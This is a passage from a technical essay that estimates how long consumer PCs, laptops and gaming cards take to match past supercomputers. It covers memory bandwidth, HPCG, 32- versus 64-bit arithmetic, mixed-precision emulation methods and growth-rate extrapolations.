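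Most of the series uses one core, which suits the Cray-1 but leaves most of a modern chip idle. When Longbottom ran four copies of the Livermore loops at once on the 2021 laptop, each copy slowed by about a fifth, but together they did 1,134 times as much work as the Cray-1 in the same time, compared with 359 times for one copy running alone. An owner with several jobs to run can benefit from the larger speedup, but a single program that cannot use more than one core gets only the smaller one.

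Sharing has the opposite effect. Many researchers used the SP2 at the same time, as was normal for such machines, while a laptop usually has one user. If ten people shared a supercomputer equally, each had a tenth of its speed on average. A home computer would reach that speed six or seven years before it matched the whole machine, again assuming a doubling every two years. The lag was therefore shorter than the tests suggest for ordinary researchers, though not for the few projects that could have the entire machine to themselves.

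### Memory capacity and bandwidth

These programs all use little memory. The 1,000-equation problem takes up 8 megabytes, and the 100-equation problem takes up 80 kilobytes. Real work on a supercomputer may need most of the machine's memory, so a home computer doing the same work needs enough memory to hold the data and enough bandwidth to move it to the processor quickly.

Memory is not an obstacle to matching the Cray-1, which had 8 megabytes. Home PCs commonly had that much by about 1995, around the time they matched its speed. The processor in Longbottom's 2021 laptop has 8 megabytes of cache, the fast memory on the chip itself, so it could hold everything the Cray-1 could hold in memory.

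Later supercomputers such as the CM-5 and ASCI Red, by contrast, had more total memory bandwidth than a typical PC has in 2026. Each of the CM-5's 1,024 nodes had 32 megabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 512 megabytes per second, for totals of about 33 gigabytes and 524 gigabytes per second. ASCI Red, when complete in late 1997, had about 4,500 nodes at 533 megabytes per second each, or about 2,400 gigabytes per second in total. A typical PC in 2026 has 16 gigabytes of memory and two memory channels with a combined bandwidth of 90 gigabytes per second. A high-end PC might have 128 gigabytes of main memory and a graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has another 32 gigabytes of much faster memory.

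| Machine | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CM-5, 1993 | 32 | 520 |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | about 600 | 2,400 |
| Typical PC, 2026 | 16 | 90 |
| High-end PC, 2026: main memory | 128 | 90 to 100 |
| High-end PC, 2026: graphics card | 32 | 1,790 |

These figures are all specifications, and they make the old machines look faster than they were in practice. A CM-5 node could read its own 32 megabytes of memory at full speed, but data from other nodes had to cross a far slower network.

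Laptops matched the CM-5's speed after 18 to 20 years. Enthusiasts could match its memory capacity after about as long, by putting 32 gigabytes in a desktop PC from around 2011, but the typical PC still has only half that much after 33 years. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X graphics card came within 3% of the CM-5's memory bandwidth in 2015, after 22 years, but it had just 4 gigabytes of memory. Apple's Mac Studio of March 2022 was probably the first consumer computer with both the capacity and the bandwidth in one memory, a lag of almost 29 years. It was an expensive desktop, so this is close to the earliest possible date.

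The CM-5's memory bandwidth is still nearly six times that of an ordinary PC's main memory. A typical desktop had about 21 gigabytes per second in 2011, and bandwidth has doubled roughly every seven years since. If that continues, PCs will match the CM-5 in the mid-2040s, a lag of about 50 years.

Twenty-nine years later, a fast laptop can reach ASCI Red's speed but not match its memory. The RTX 5090 has three quarters of ASCI Red's memory bandwidth but a twentieth of its capacity. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio for about $9,500 with 512 gigabytes of memory, close to ASCI Red's capacity, but with a third of its bandwidth.

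### HPCG, a test limited by memory

Slow memory matters less when a program uses each number it fetches more often. Longbottom varied this reuse on the 2021 laptop, using 32-bit numbers. With two operations per number, the speed fell from 122 gigaFLOP/s when the data fitted in cache to 14 when they had to come from main memory. With 32 operations per number, it fell only from 326 to 222. Linpack is an extreme case of reuse, so slow memory affects it little.

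The HPCG test (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), which Dongarra designed with Piotr Luszczek and Mike Heroux, is close to the other extreme. It also solves Ax = b, but the matrix is *sparse*, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. Such equations arise when a program divides a volume of air, metal or fuel into a three-dimensional grid. Each point depends only on itself and its neighbours, so each equation in HPCG has at most 27 unknowns, however large the grid. HPCG starts with a guess, multiplies the matrix by it to find the error, and uses the result to choose a better guess. Every round goes through the whole matrix and uses each nonzero entry for one multiplication and one addition. Each of these entries takes 8 bytes, plus typically 4 for its position, so HPCG reads about 6 bytes from memory per FLOP.

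TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the June results beside the Linpack scores, and Dongarra gives them as shares of peak.

| Machine | Linpack (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.3% |

LineShine, which kept first place with the same score in November, reaches 80% of its peak speed on Linpack but less than 1% on HPCG. It is five times as fast as Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the TOP500 in 2020, on Linpack's dense equations but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG's sparse ones. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but has barely a third of its HPCG score. Dongarra says that Linpack no longer tracks the speed of real applications closely, because machines now have ample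 capacity for arithmetic. Most simulations on the largest machines, such as those of climate, combustion or nuclear reactors, use sparse equations.

A PC that matches an old machine on Linpack can therefore take over only some of its work. It can take over anything that ran on a Cray-1, because the data fit in cache, and jobs from later machines that do a lot of arithmetic on little data. A typical PC cannot hold a sparse simulation that filled the CM-5's 32 gigabytes. A PC with 64 gigabytes could hold it, but would run it at no more than about 15 gigaFLOP/s if it needs 6 bytes of memory traffic per FLOP. The same limit for the CM-5 is 87 gigaFLOP/s, although its slow network would have kept it well below that. The PC might still be faster on some simulations, but its Linpack score does not guarantee it.

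Today's fastest supercomputers are short of bandwidth too, so their lead over PCs is smaller on HPCG. LineShine's peak is about 6.4 million times the speed of Dongarra's 2026 laptop, but on HPCG it is about 1.5 million times as fast as a PC limited to 15 gigaFLOP/s. The HPCG gap will probably still take longer to close, because the bandwidth of ordinary PCs has been doubling only about every seven years.

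## How the number format changes the answer

In June 2008, eleven years after ASCI Red took first place on the TOP500, AMD began selling a $199 graphics card with an advertised speed of one teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. By 2026, Dongarra's laptop had not reached half that speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The lag for ASCI Red is therefore at least 18 years longer when measured by the laptop's 64-bit speed than by the card's 32-bit speed.

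### ASCI Red's matching dates

ASCI Red's record of 1.068 teraFLOP/s dates from June 1997, but *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* reports that a 3,632-node part of the machine reached 1.06 teraFLOP/s in December 1996. Counting from then would add half a year to every lag below. The machine's entry in the TOP500 database lists a peak of 1.453 teraFLOP/s, which is fairer to compare with a chip maker's peak.

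AMD (2008) announced the Radeon HD 4850 as the first teraFLOP/s graphics card. *ATI Radeon HD 4870 introduces GDDR5 performance, pushes 1.2 teraFLOPS* (De Maesschalck, 2008) lists its 800 arithmetic units as running at 625 megahertz. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick in 32-bit arithmetic, so the card's peak is 1.000 teraFLOP/s, slightly below ASCI Red's score. The HD 4870, launched the same day, beat that score with a peak of 1.2 teraFLOP/s. A card with two HD 4870 chips followed that August and also exceeded ASCI Red's peak, so the lag in 32-bit arithmetic is 11 years whether measured against ASCI Red's score or its peak. That is a reasonable answer for work that needs only seven digits, because ASCI Red's Pentium Pro processors were no faster at 32-bit arithmetic than at 64-bit.

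In 64-bit arithmetic, the first gaming card above one teraFLOP/s was probably the Radeon HD 6990, which AMD (2011) launched that March from $699. AMD's brochure lists 5.1 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit and 1.27 in 64-bit. The card has two chips, so a program has to divide its work between them. A single chip passed one teraFLOP/s in 64-bit in June 2012, when AMD (2012) launched the Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition at $499. HotHardware's *AMD Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition Review* lists its 64-bit peak as 1.08 teraFLOP/s. The card would have to run at an unrealistic 99% of that peak to match ASCI Red's Linpack score.

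Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* reports speeds measured with a program that draws a fractal in 64-bit arithmetic. The HD 7970 GHz Edition reached 934 gigaFLOP/s and Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan about 1,140. Nvidia put the Titan on sale in February 2013 with an advertised 64-bit speed of 1.3 teraFLOP/s. Smith (2013) explains in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX Titan, Part 1* that this figure assumes the slowest clock speed the chip might fall to. At its normal clock speed the peak works out to 1.5 teraFLOP/s, so the Titan was ahead of ASCI Red on both peak and measured speed. The fractal program is not Linpack, though, and Tom's Hardware had to estimate how many operations it does.

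PC processors took much longer. Intel advertised its 18-core Core i9 of 2017 as a "Teraflop CPU", but the workstation maker Puget Systems measured 977 gigaFLOP/s on Linpack, in *Intel Core-i9 7900X and 7980XE Skylake-X Linux Linpack Performance*. At about $2,000, that chip was too expensive to be mainstream. AMD's Ryzen 9 7950X, from September 2022, cost $700. Puget Systems first measured 928 to 972 gigaFLOP/s on it, using a program compiled for the previous generation of chips. It then measured 1,011 with a version compiled for the new chip, in *Ryzen 7950x Zen4 AVX512 Performance With AMD AOCCv4 HPL HPCG HPL-MxP*.

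A mainstream processor reached one teraFLOP/s on Linpack after 25 years but was still 5% short of ASCI Red. Its successor, the Ryzen 9 9950X of August 2024, has almost certainly closed the gap. AMD widened the data paths to 512 bits, which doubled the 64-bit operations per core from 16 to 32 per clock cycle. At 4.3 gigahertz, the chip's 16 cores have a combined peak of 2.2 teraFLOP/s, and less than half of that is enough to match ASCI Red.

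| Device | Date | TeraFLOP/s | Format and kind of figure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radeon HD 4870 | June 2008 | 1.2 | 32-bit peak | 11 years |
| Radeon HD 6990, two chips | March 2011 | 1.27 | 64-bit peak | nearly 14 years |
| Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition | June 2012 | 1.08 | 64-bit peak | 15 years |
| GeForce GTX Titan | February 2013 | 1.14 | 64-bit, fractal program | nearly 16 years |
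| Ryzen 9 7950X | September 2022 | 1.01 | 64-bit Linpack | 25 years, 5% short |
| Ryzen 9 9950X | August 2024 | 2.2 | 64-bit peak | 27 years |

None of these devices had enough memory to repeat ASCI Red's run, which solved a system of 215,000 equations. The matrix for that system takes up 370 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers. The 7950X solved a system of 80,576 equations, which nearly filled its 64 gigabytes of memory.

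### BlueGene/L and the RTX 4090

In 64-bit arithmetic, IBM's BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2004, was 55 times as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from October 2022. BlueGene/L ran Linpack at 70.72 teraFLOP/s, while the card has a 64-bit peak of 1.29 teraFLOP/s. BlueGene/L cost around 22 million euros and the card about 2,000 euros. A popular comparison puts the card ahead by using its 32-bit speed of about 83 teraFLOP/s. Mein-MMO's *A modern graphics card from Nvidia has more computing power* repeats that comparison but also supplies the correction.

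The claim is doubtful even for 32-bit arithmetic, because it compares the card's peak speed with the supercomputer's measured speed. BlueGene/L had 32,768 processors running at 700 megahertz, each able to do four operations per clock tick, for a peak of 91.8 teraFLOP/s. The first gaming card with a higher 32-bit peak was the RTX 5090, released in January 2025, at about 105 teraFLOP/s. Gaming cards therefore took 18 to 20 years to match BlueGene/L in 32-bit.

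In 64-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 is comparable to the top supercomputers of the late 1990s. It is faster than ASCI Red was in 1997 but only about half as fast as ASCI Red was by 1999, when it reached 2.38 teraFLOP/s. The next leader, ASCI White, started at 4.9 teraFLOP/s in November 2000, according to R&D World.

### Roadrunner and the desktop petaFLOP/s

In October 2025 Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that cost about $4,000 at launch and has an advertised speed of one petaFLOP/s. Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, so the lag appears to be 17 years.

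The DGX Spark's one petaFLOP/s is a peak for 4-bit numbers with "sparsity", which means that if two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. Nvidia counts those skipped multiplications in the petaFLOP/s. Without them, the peak is about 500 teraFLOP/s. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which is enough precision for AI models but generally not for a physical simulation.

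The graphics processor in the DGX Spark has 6,144 arithmetic units running at around 2.5 gigahertz, so its 32-bit peak is about 31 teraFLOP/s. If its 64-bit speed is 1/64 of that, as in the RTX 4090, its 64-bit peak would be a little under 0.5 teraFLOP/s. Roadrunner's Linpack score was about 2,000 times as high, and even ASCI Red's was twice as high.

### Why 64-bit speed on gaming cards stopped rising

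Between the GTX Titan of 2013 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, the 32-bit peak of Nvidia's best gaming card rose from 4.5 to about 105 teraFLOP/s, while its 64-bit peak rose only from 1.5 to about 1.6. At that rate of 64-bit growth, a gaming card would match BlueGene/L in roughly 500 years. This is useless as a forecast, because 64-bit speed barely grew as a result of decisions that Nvidia could reverse, but it shows how badly the formula for a projected lag can fail when manufacturers stop trying to improve the speed it extrapolates.

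Smith writes that Nvidia limited 64-bit speed on its gaming cards partly so that they would not compete with its more expensive Quadro and Tesla cards. The GTX 680 had very few 64-bit units. The GTX 580 had more, but Nvidia restricted them artificially. On the Titan, owners could turn on the full 64-bit speed, a third of the 32-bit rate, in the control panel. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* found that Nvidia ran the 64-bit units at an eighth of the chip's clock speed by default, which cut the rate to 1/24. Nvidia also had a technical reason for this default, because at full speed the 64-bit units used so much power that the rest of the chip had to slow down.

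Manufacturing cost became more important later. By 2016 Nvidia was designing separate large chips for data centres and for games. PC Perspective's *Is Enterprise Ascending Outside of Consumer Viability?* (2016) describes a gaming chip that ran 64-bit arithmetic at 1/32 of the 32-bit rate, while the data-centre chip ran it at 1/2. The gaming chip measured 471 square millimetres, compared with about 600 for Nvidia's earlier top gaming chips. Smaller chips cost less to make because more of them fit on a wafer and a smaller share have defects. The card still sold for $200 more than its predecessors.

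The two explanations apply to different periods. The GTX 580 and the Titan already contained the 64-bit units, so manufacturing cost cannot explain the restriction. Later cards lack most of these units, so no change of settings could restore full 64-bit speed. Gamers have little reason to object, because 32-bit accuracy is more than enough for a screen only a few thousand pixels wide.

AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, was one notable exception, with a 64-bit peak of about 3.4 teraFLOP/s. That passed ASCI Red's final score of 2.38 teraFLOP/s, 19 years later. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that the card was still far ahead of every other consumer card on a 2023 list.

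### The same trade in data centres

Nvidia has now made a similar choice for its data-centre chips. Dongarra compares the peak speeds of three generations in teraFLOP/s (or trillions of integer operations per second). The figures are for tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step.

| | H200 | B200 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 67 | 40 | 33 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
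| 8-bit integer | 1,979 | 4,500 | 250 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |

The H200 is 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, and Rubin is 121 times as fast. AI companies buy most of these chips and have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. Programs that can't use tensor cores have lost less 64-bit speed than these ratios suggest, because the chips' ordinary 64-bit units have stayed between 33 and 40 teraFLOP/s. Still, The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* notes that many customers who move from Hopper (the H200's generation) to Blackwell (the B200's) will pay more for less 64-bit speed.

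If future supercomputers use chips that are no faster in 64-bit arithmetic than earlier ones, their builders can raise Linpack scores only by buying more chips. The scores that home computers have to match should then rise more slowly. But the lag won't shorten much while gaming cards aren't getting faster in 64-bit either, and records that already exist won't change.

### Iterative refinement

Low-precision units can still produce answers with 64-bit accuracy, for example by computing a rough answer quickly and then correcting it. Dongarra says the original motivation for this method was the gap between the Sony PlayStation's 32-bit and 64-bit speeds.

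For example, suppose someone has to solve 7*x* = 1 and knows 1/7 only to two digits, as 0.14. The first guess is *x* = 0.14, but 7 × 0.14 is 0.98, which is 0.02 too small. Multiplying this error by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.0028, so *x* becomes 0.1428. The error is now 0.0004, the next correction is 0.000056, and *x* becomes 0.142856. The true value is 0.142857. Each round makes the answer about 50 times as accurate but still uses 0.14 for 1/7, so only the error has to be calculated precisely.

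For a large system Ax = b, the program does the same thing with matrices:

1. Convert A to a short format, such as 16-bit.
2. Factor A into two triangular matrices, L and U, by Gaussian elimination in the short format. These play the part of the 0.14.
3. Use L and U to find a rough solution *x*.
4. Calculate the error, r = b − Ax, in 64-bit arithmetic with the original A.
5. Use L and U again to solve Az = r for a correction *z*, and add it to *x*.
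6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the error is small enough.

This saves time because nearly all the work is in step 2. Factoring takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, while each round of correction takes a small multiple of *n*². With 100,000 equations, calculating the error once takes 0.003% as many operations as the factoring.

The method needs extra memory because the program has to keep the original matrix as well as the factors. Dongarra puts the total at 1.5 times the normal amount. The method can also fail on systems where a tiny change to the equations greatly changes the answer, because rough factors are then unreliable. Nicholas Higham and Erin Carson showed that using GMRES, a more robust iterative method, in step 5 can handle many of these cases.

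HPL-MxP is a version of Linpack that allows this method. Its scoring formula is the same whichever number formats a machine uses, so the score is the speed that a machine using only 64-bit arithmetic would need to finish in the same time. In Dongarra's table for June 2026, El Capitan scores 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.6 times its ordinary Linpack result. LineShine is fourth with 7.9 exaFLOP/s, only 3.6 times its ordinary result.

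The Ryzen 9 7950X scored 3,975 gigaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP in Puget Systems' test, 3.9 times its 64-bit Linpack speed. It solved 98,304 equations in 159 seconds, and less than two seconds of that went to refinement. A processor's 32-bit peak is normally only about twice its 64-bit peak, so the program must have used a format shorter than 32 bits for the factoring.

A factor of 3.9 is about two doublings, so refinement brings the matching date forward by four years at the illustrative rate of one doubling every two years, and by ten years at the five-year doubling time of Dongarra's recent laptops. For ASCI Red, it brings the date forward by around five to seven years. Puget Systems measured 639 gigaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic on a ten-core Core i9 from 2017. Refinement with 32-bit factors could have nearly doubled that speed, enough to match ASCI Red after 20 years.

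Gaming cards should gain far more because their 64-bit units are so slow. Assuming an RTX 4090 can factor a matrix at 60% of its 32-bit peak, it would solve dense systems at about 50 teraFLOP/s with 64-bit accuracy, though its 24 gigabytes of memory would hold only about 45,000 equations. Japan's Earth Simulator ran at 35.86 teraFLOP/s in 2002, so the lag would be 20 years. In plain 64-bit arithmetic, no gaming card comes close to that speed.

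Today's supercomputers also benefit from refinement, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them and consumer hardware. El Capitan is about 1.7 million times as fast as the 7950X on ordinary Linpack and 4.2 million times as fast on HPL-MxP.

### The Ozaki scheme

Iterative refinement applies to problems with an error that the program can calculate and correct. The Ozaki scheme is more general because it does the 64-bit matrix multiplication itself on low-precision units, so an existing program can use it without a new algorithm. It is based on work that Katsuhisa Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012.

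The method works like long multiplication. A device that can only multiply two-digit numbers can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if the first is split into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding gives the exact answer, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

With matrices A and B and 8-bit integer units, the steps are:

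1. Scale each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, so that its entries become whole numbers of a common size.
2. Split every entry into slices. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, and an 8-bit integer has room for a sign and 7 bits, so eight slices are enough.
3. Multiply each slice of A by each slice of B on the 8-bit units, and add up the products as 32-bit integers. Integer sums have no rounding errors as long as they fit.
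4. Shift each result to its proper place and add them all in 64-bit arithmetic.

Splitting each of the two matrices into eight slices produces 64 matrix multiplications, but the program can skip those that only affect digits beyond 64-bit accuracy, which leaves 36. The B200 can do 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by 36 gives 125 teraFLOP/s, three times the chip's 64-bit peak. The same calculation for Rubin gives only 7 teraFLOP/s, well below the 33 teraFLOP/s it can do directly in 64-bit arithmetic.

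This is why researchers have been moving the method to other formats. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts a newer version, Ozaki-II, to 8-bit floating-point units because Nvidia has cut 8-bit integer speed on Rubin and on Blackwell Ultra, the chip before it. Ozaki-II uses remainders instead of slices. To calculate 8 × 9, for example, a program can find the product's remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 7, which are 0, 2 and 2. The only number below 105 with those remainders is 72. Each divisor needs one matrix multiplication, so the work grows in proportion to the number of divisors, whereas with slices it grows with the square of the number of slices. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) also uses 8-bit floating-point units, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) uses 4-bit ones.

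Home users can benefit too. Bayraktar (2025) announced in a talk that Nvidia would release 64-bit emulation for four generations of its chips, including Ada, the generation used in the RTX 4090. Step 4 is awkward on gaming cards because it still needs 64-bit units, and these cards have few of them. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, avoids using those units by emulating the 64-bit arithmetic in step 4 as well.

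The RTX 4090 can do about 660 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so using 36 8-bit multiplications for each 64-bit one would limit it to 18 teraFLOP/s. Splitting and recombining the numbers also takes time, so half that speed, 9 teraFLOP/s, is a more realistic guess. The card would then be seven times as fast as its own 64-bit units and would pass ASCI White, which R&D World lists at 7.2 teraFLOP/s in June 2001. The lag would be 21 years if measured to the card's release, or about 24 if measured to the release of Nvidia's software. For the DGX Spark, the limit is about 7 teraFLOP/s, assuming its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, and Roadrunner would still be about 150 times as fast.

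Emulation can't shorten the time gaming cards took to match ASCI Red, because cards from 2011 to 2013 matched it before any gaming card had tensor cores. It also doesn't help with sparse equations, because memory limits how fast they can be solved. In Puget Systems' tests, the 7950X solved dense equations at 1,011 gigaFLOP/s but reached 10.5 gigaFLOP/s on HPCG, a benchmark that solves sparse equations.

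## Why the lag exists: prices, budgets and growth rates

Most of a supercomputer's speed comes from running thousands of processors at once, which only governments and large companies can afford. Consumer devices can later match that speed with a single chip because affordable chips get faster every year. The lag therefore depends on how far ahead the supercomputer starts and how fast consumer devices improve.

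### The formula

Suppose a supercomputer is *R* times as fast as a consumer device on the day its owners switch it on, and consumer speed grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a new consumer device is *g*^*t* times as fast as the first one. It matches the supercomputer when *g*^*t* = *R*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

lag = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

This is the formula for a projected lag with the age of the record set to zero.

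Doubling *R* adds only one doubling time to the lag, so a rough value of *R* is good enough. At *g* = 1.45, even a tenfold error in *R* shifts the lag by only six years. The value of *g* matters more, especially when *R* is large. If *R* is 5 million, lowering *g* from 1.45 to 1.33 adds 12 years.

*R* is the product of two ratios:

*R* = (price of the supercomputer / price of the device) × (supercomputer's FLOP/s per dollar / device's FLOP/s per dollar).

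Suppose a supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as a PC and delivers twice as much speed per dollar, so that *R* is 20,000. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each ratio adds its own number of years to the lag. At *g* = 1.59, the difference in price adds 20 years and the difference in speed per dollar adds another year and a half.

A supercomputer always costs far more than a consumer computer, but it can deliver either more or less speed per dollar. Part of its price pays for a network, cooling and other equipment that does no arithmetic. But a laptop's price also includes a screen and a battery, and supercomputer buyers can choose the chips that do the most 64-bit arithmetic for the money.

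Budgets for the largest machines have grown. The CDC 6600 cost about $25 million in 2025 dollars. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that AMD is developing two machines for the US Department of Energy in a $1 billion deal. That is an average of $500 million each, 20 times the price of the CDC 6600. At *g* = 1.45, a budget 20 times as large makes the lag eight years longer.

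### The CM-5 in 1993

The CM-5 ran Linpack at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993. The fastest common PC chip on sale that month was Intel's 66 MHz Pentium. Aburto's *Linpackc* lists a speed of 10.9 megaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic for a slightly later 90 MHz Pentium. Scaling by clock speed gives about 8 megaFLOP/s for the 66 MHz chip.

In 1993, the natural choice for *g* was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often applied it to speed with a doubling time of 18 months, or a factor of 1.59 a year.

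| PC | Linpack (megaFLOP/s) | *R* | Lag at *g* = 1.59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80486, 66 MHz (1992) | 2.6 | 23,000 | 22 years |
| Pentium, 66 MHz (1993) | 8 (estimated) | 7,500 | 19 years |
| Pentium, 90 MHz (1994) | 10.9 | 5,500 | 19 years |
| Pentium, 100 MHz (1994) | 12 | 5,000 | 18 years |

Laptops matched the CM-5 after 18 to 20 years, so the formula would have given a good forecast in 1993. This was partly luck, because the PC scores are measured speeds while the laptop figure of 70 gigaFLOP/s is probably a peak. Using the 66 MHz Pentium's peak of about 66 megaFLOP/s instead of a measured score gives an *R* of 900 and a lag of less than 15 years, at least three years too short.

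Nearly all of the CM-5's lead over a PC came from its larger budget. If the CM-5 cost $22 million, as the Cray-2 did, and a good PC cost $3,000, the price ratio was about 7,300. That is almost exactly *R*, the ratio of their speeds, so the CM-5 and the PC gave about the same speed per dollar.

Slower growth, meaning a lower *g*, lengthens the lag, as it did for CP-PACS, the leader of November 1996. A 200 MHz Pentium Pro PC of the time reached 53 megaFLOP/s in Aburto's table, so *R* was about 6,900, slightly lower than for the CM-5. The formula again gives 19 years at *g* = 1.59, but Dongarra's laptops took up to 30. Since *R* was no larger, the extra years must come from slower growth in laptop speed. High-end desktops came much closer to the formula's 19 years. The ten-core Core i9 that Puget Systems tested went on sale in 2017 and ran Linpack at 639 gigaFLOP/s, well above CP-PACS's 368,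 so their lag was at most 21 years.

### LineShine in 2026

LineShine's Linpack speed is 2.198 exaFLOP/s and Dongarra's laptop of August 2026 does 426 gigaFLOP/s, so *R* is about 5.2 million, roughly 700 times the CM-5's *R*. If consumer speed were still growing at its 1990s rate, this increase in *R* would add only 14 years to the lag, but consumer speed is growing more slowly now.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Projected lag | Year of match |
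| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.59 | Moore's law, doubling every 18 months | 33 years | 2059 |
| 1.45 | speed per processor in supercomputers up to 2015 | 42 years | 2068 |
| 1.33 | Dongarra's laptops since July 2011 | 54 years | 2080 |
| 1.18 | Dongarra's laptops since October 2015 | 93 years | 2119 |
| 1.13 | from the notebook of early 2012 to the laptop of 2026 | 126 years | 2152 |

All of these dates are extrapolations that assume one growth rate will hold for between three decades and more than a century. No growth rate in computing has held that long without a break. The three lowest rates are also only as reliable as the laptop figures, and the 1.33 depends on the doubtful reading of 2011. The table is more useful for showing how uncertain LineShine's lag is on this measure than for picking a year.

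Changing the growth rate affects the lag more than choosing a faster consumer device. The Ryzen 9 9950X desktop chip has a 64-bit peak of 2.2 teraFLOP/s, about five times the laptop's speed. With that chip as the starting point, the lag is 37 years at *g* = 1.45 and 83 years at *g* = 1.18.

Unlike the CM-5, LineShine probably delivers much more speed per dollar than the laptop. If LineShine cost $500 million, the average for AMD's two machines, and the laptop cost $2,000, the price ratio is 250,000 and LineShine gets about 21 times as much 64-bit speed from each dollar. At *g* = 1.45, the larger budget accounts for 33 years of the lag and the higher speed per dollar for eight. The $500 million is a guess, but at twice that price LineShine would still have a tenfold advantage. These figures apply only to 64-bit arithmetic.

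In 32-bit arithmetic, consumer hardware starts much closer to LineShine. If LineShine's chips are twice as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit, its 32-bit peak is about 5.5 exaFLOP/s. The RTX 5090 gaming card has a peak of 105 teraFLOP/s, so *R* is 52,000, a hundredth of the value for the laptop. But the 32-bit peak of Nvidia's best gaming card grew only 30% a year between 2013 and 2025. At that rate, the lag is still 41 years.

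### How fast supercomputers have grown

If supercomputers and consumer devices improved at the same rate, *R* would stay constant and every record would have the same lag. When supercomputer speed grows by a larger factor *s* each year, *R* grows by a factor of *s*/*g* each year, and the lag for each year's new machine is ln(*s*/*g*) / ln(*g*) years longer than for the previous year's. With *s* = 1.91 and *g* = 1.59, the lag increases by 0.4 years each year, so a machine that took the record ten years later would have a lag four years longer.

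Strohmaier and colleagues fitted the growth rate of 1.91 to the TOP500 up to 2008. To find out why it was higher than the 1.59 of Moore's law, they looked at the new systems on each list, excluding those with GPUs or other special processors, and counted their *sockets*, the places on a circuit board that each hold one processor chip. Until 2008, the average number of sockets in a new system grew by a factor of 1.29 a year, and the speed per socket grew by 1.45. Their product is 1.87, close to the growth of the whole list.

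After 2008, speed per socket kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year, but the number of sockets grew by a factor of only 1.07. Together, these give a factor of 1.55 a year, which matches the rate found for the last system on the list. Over 11 years, the pre-2008 rate multiplies speed by about 1,000 and the newer rate by about 100.

This matters for the lag because a home computer normally has one processor. Its owner benefits when each processor gets faster, but not when a laboratory buys more of them. Before 2008, the speed advantage of supercomputers over a single processor grew by 29% a year because they used more processors.

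Other studies also find a slowdown, but they date it differently. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* summarises a 2019 study he did with Zachary Schmidt and Samuel Naffziger, which counted each supercomputer once, in the year it started operation. It found that the speed of the most powerful machine doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009 and then every 2.3 years until 2019. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the slowdown to the second half of 2013 and gives an average doubling time of 1.87 years. That average is hard to reconcile with the lists, in which No. 1 became about 20 million times as fast between 1993 and 2023, doubling every 15 months on average.

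The figures for No. 500 now extend to November 2026. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the latest list, gives its speed as 2.857 petaFLOP/s, up 7.3% from the 2.66 that TOP500 reported in June. It was 165 teraFLOP/s in 2015, so it has grown by a factor of about 1.28 a year since then. That average hides a second slowdown:

| Period | Growth of No. 500 a year |
| --- | --- |
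| 1993 to 2008 | 1.91 |
| 2008 to 2015 | 1.55 |
| June 2015 to June 2019 | 1.57 |
| June 2019 to November 2026 | 1.15 |

Since 2019, the No. 500 system has improved no faster than Dongarra's laptops, so the gap between them has stopped widening. The No. 1 system's speed grew by a factor of 1.47 a year between June 2019 and June 2026, but most of that growth came from two jumps, to Fugaku in 2020 and Frontier in 2022. From Frontier's first score to LineShine's, it grew by a factor of only 1.19 a year.

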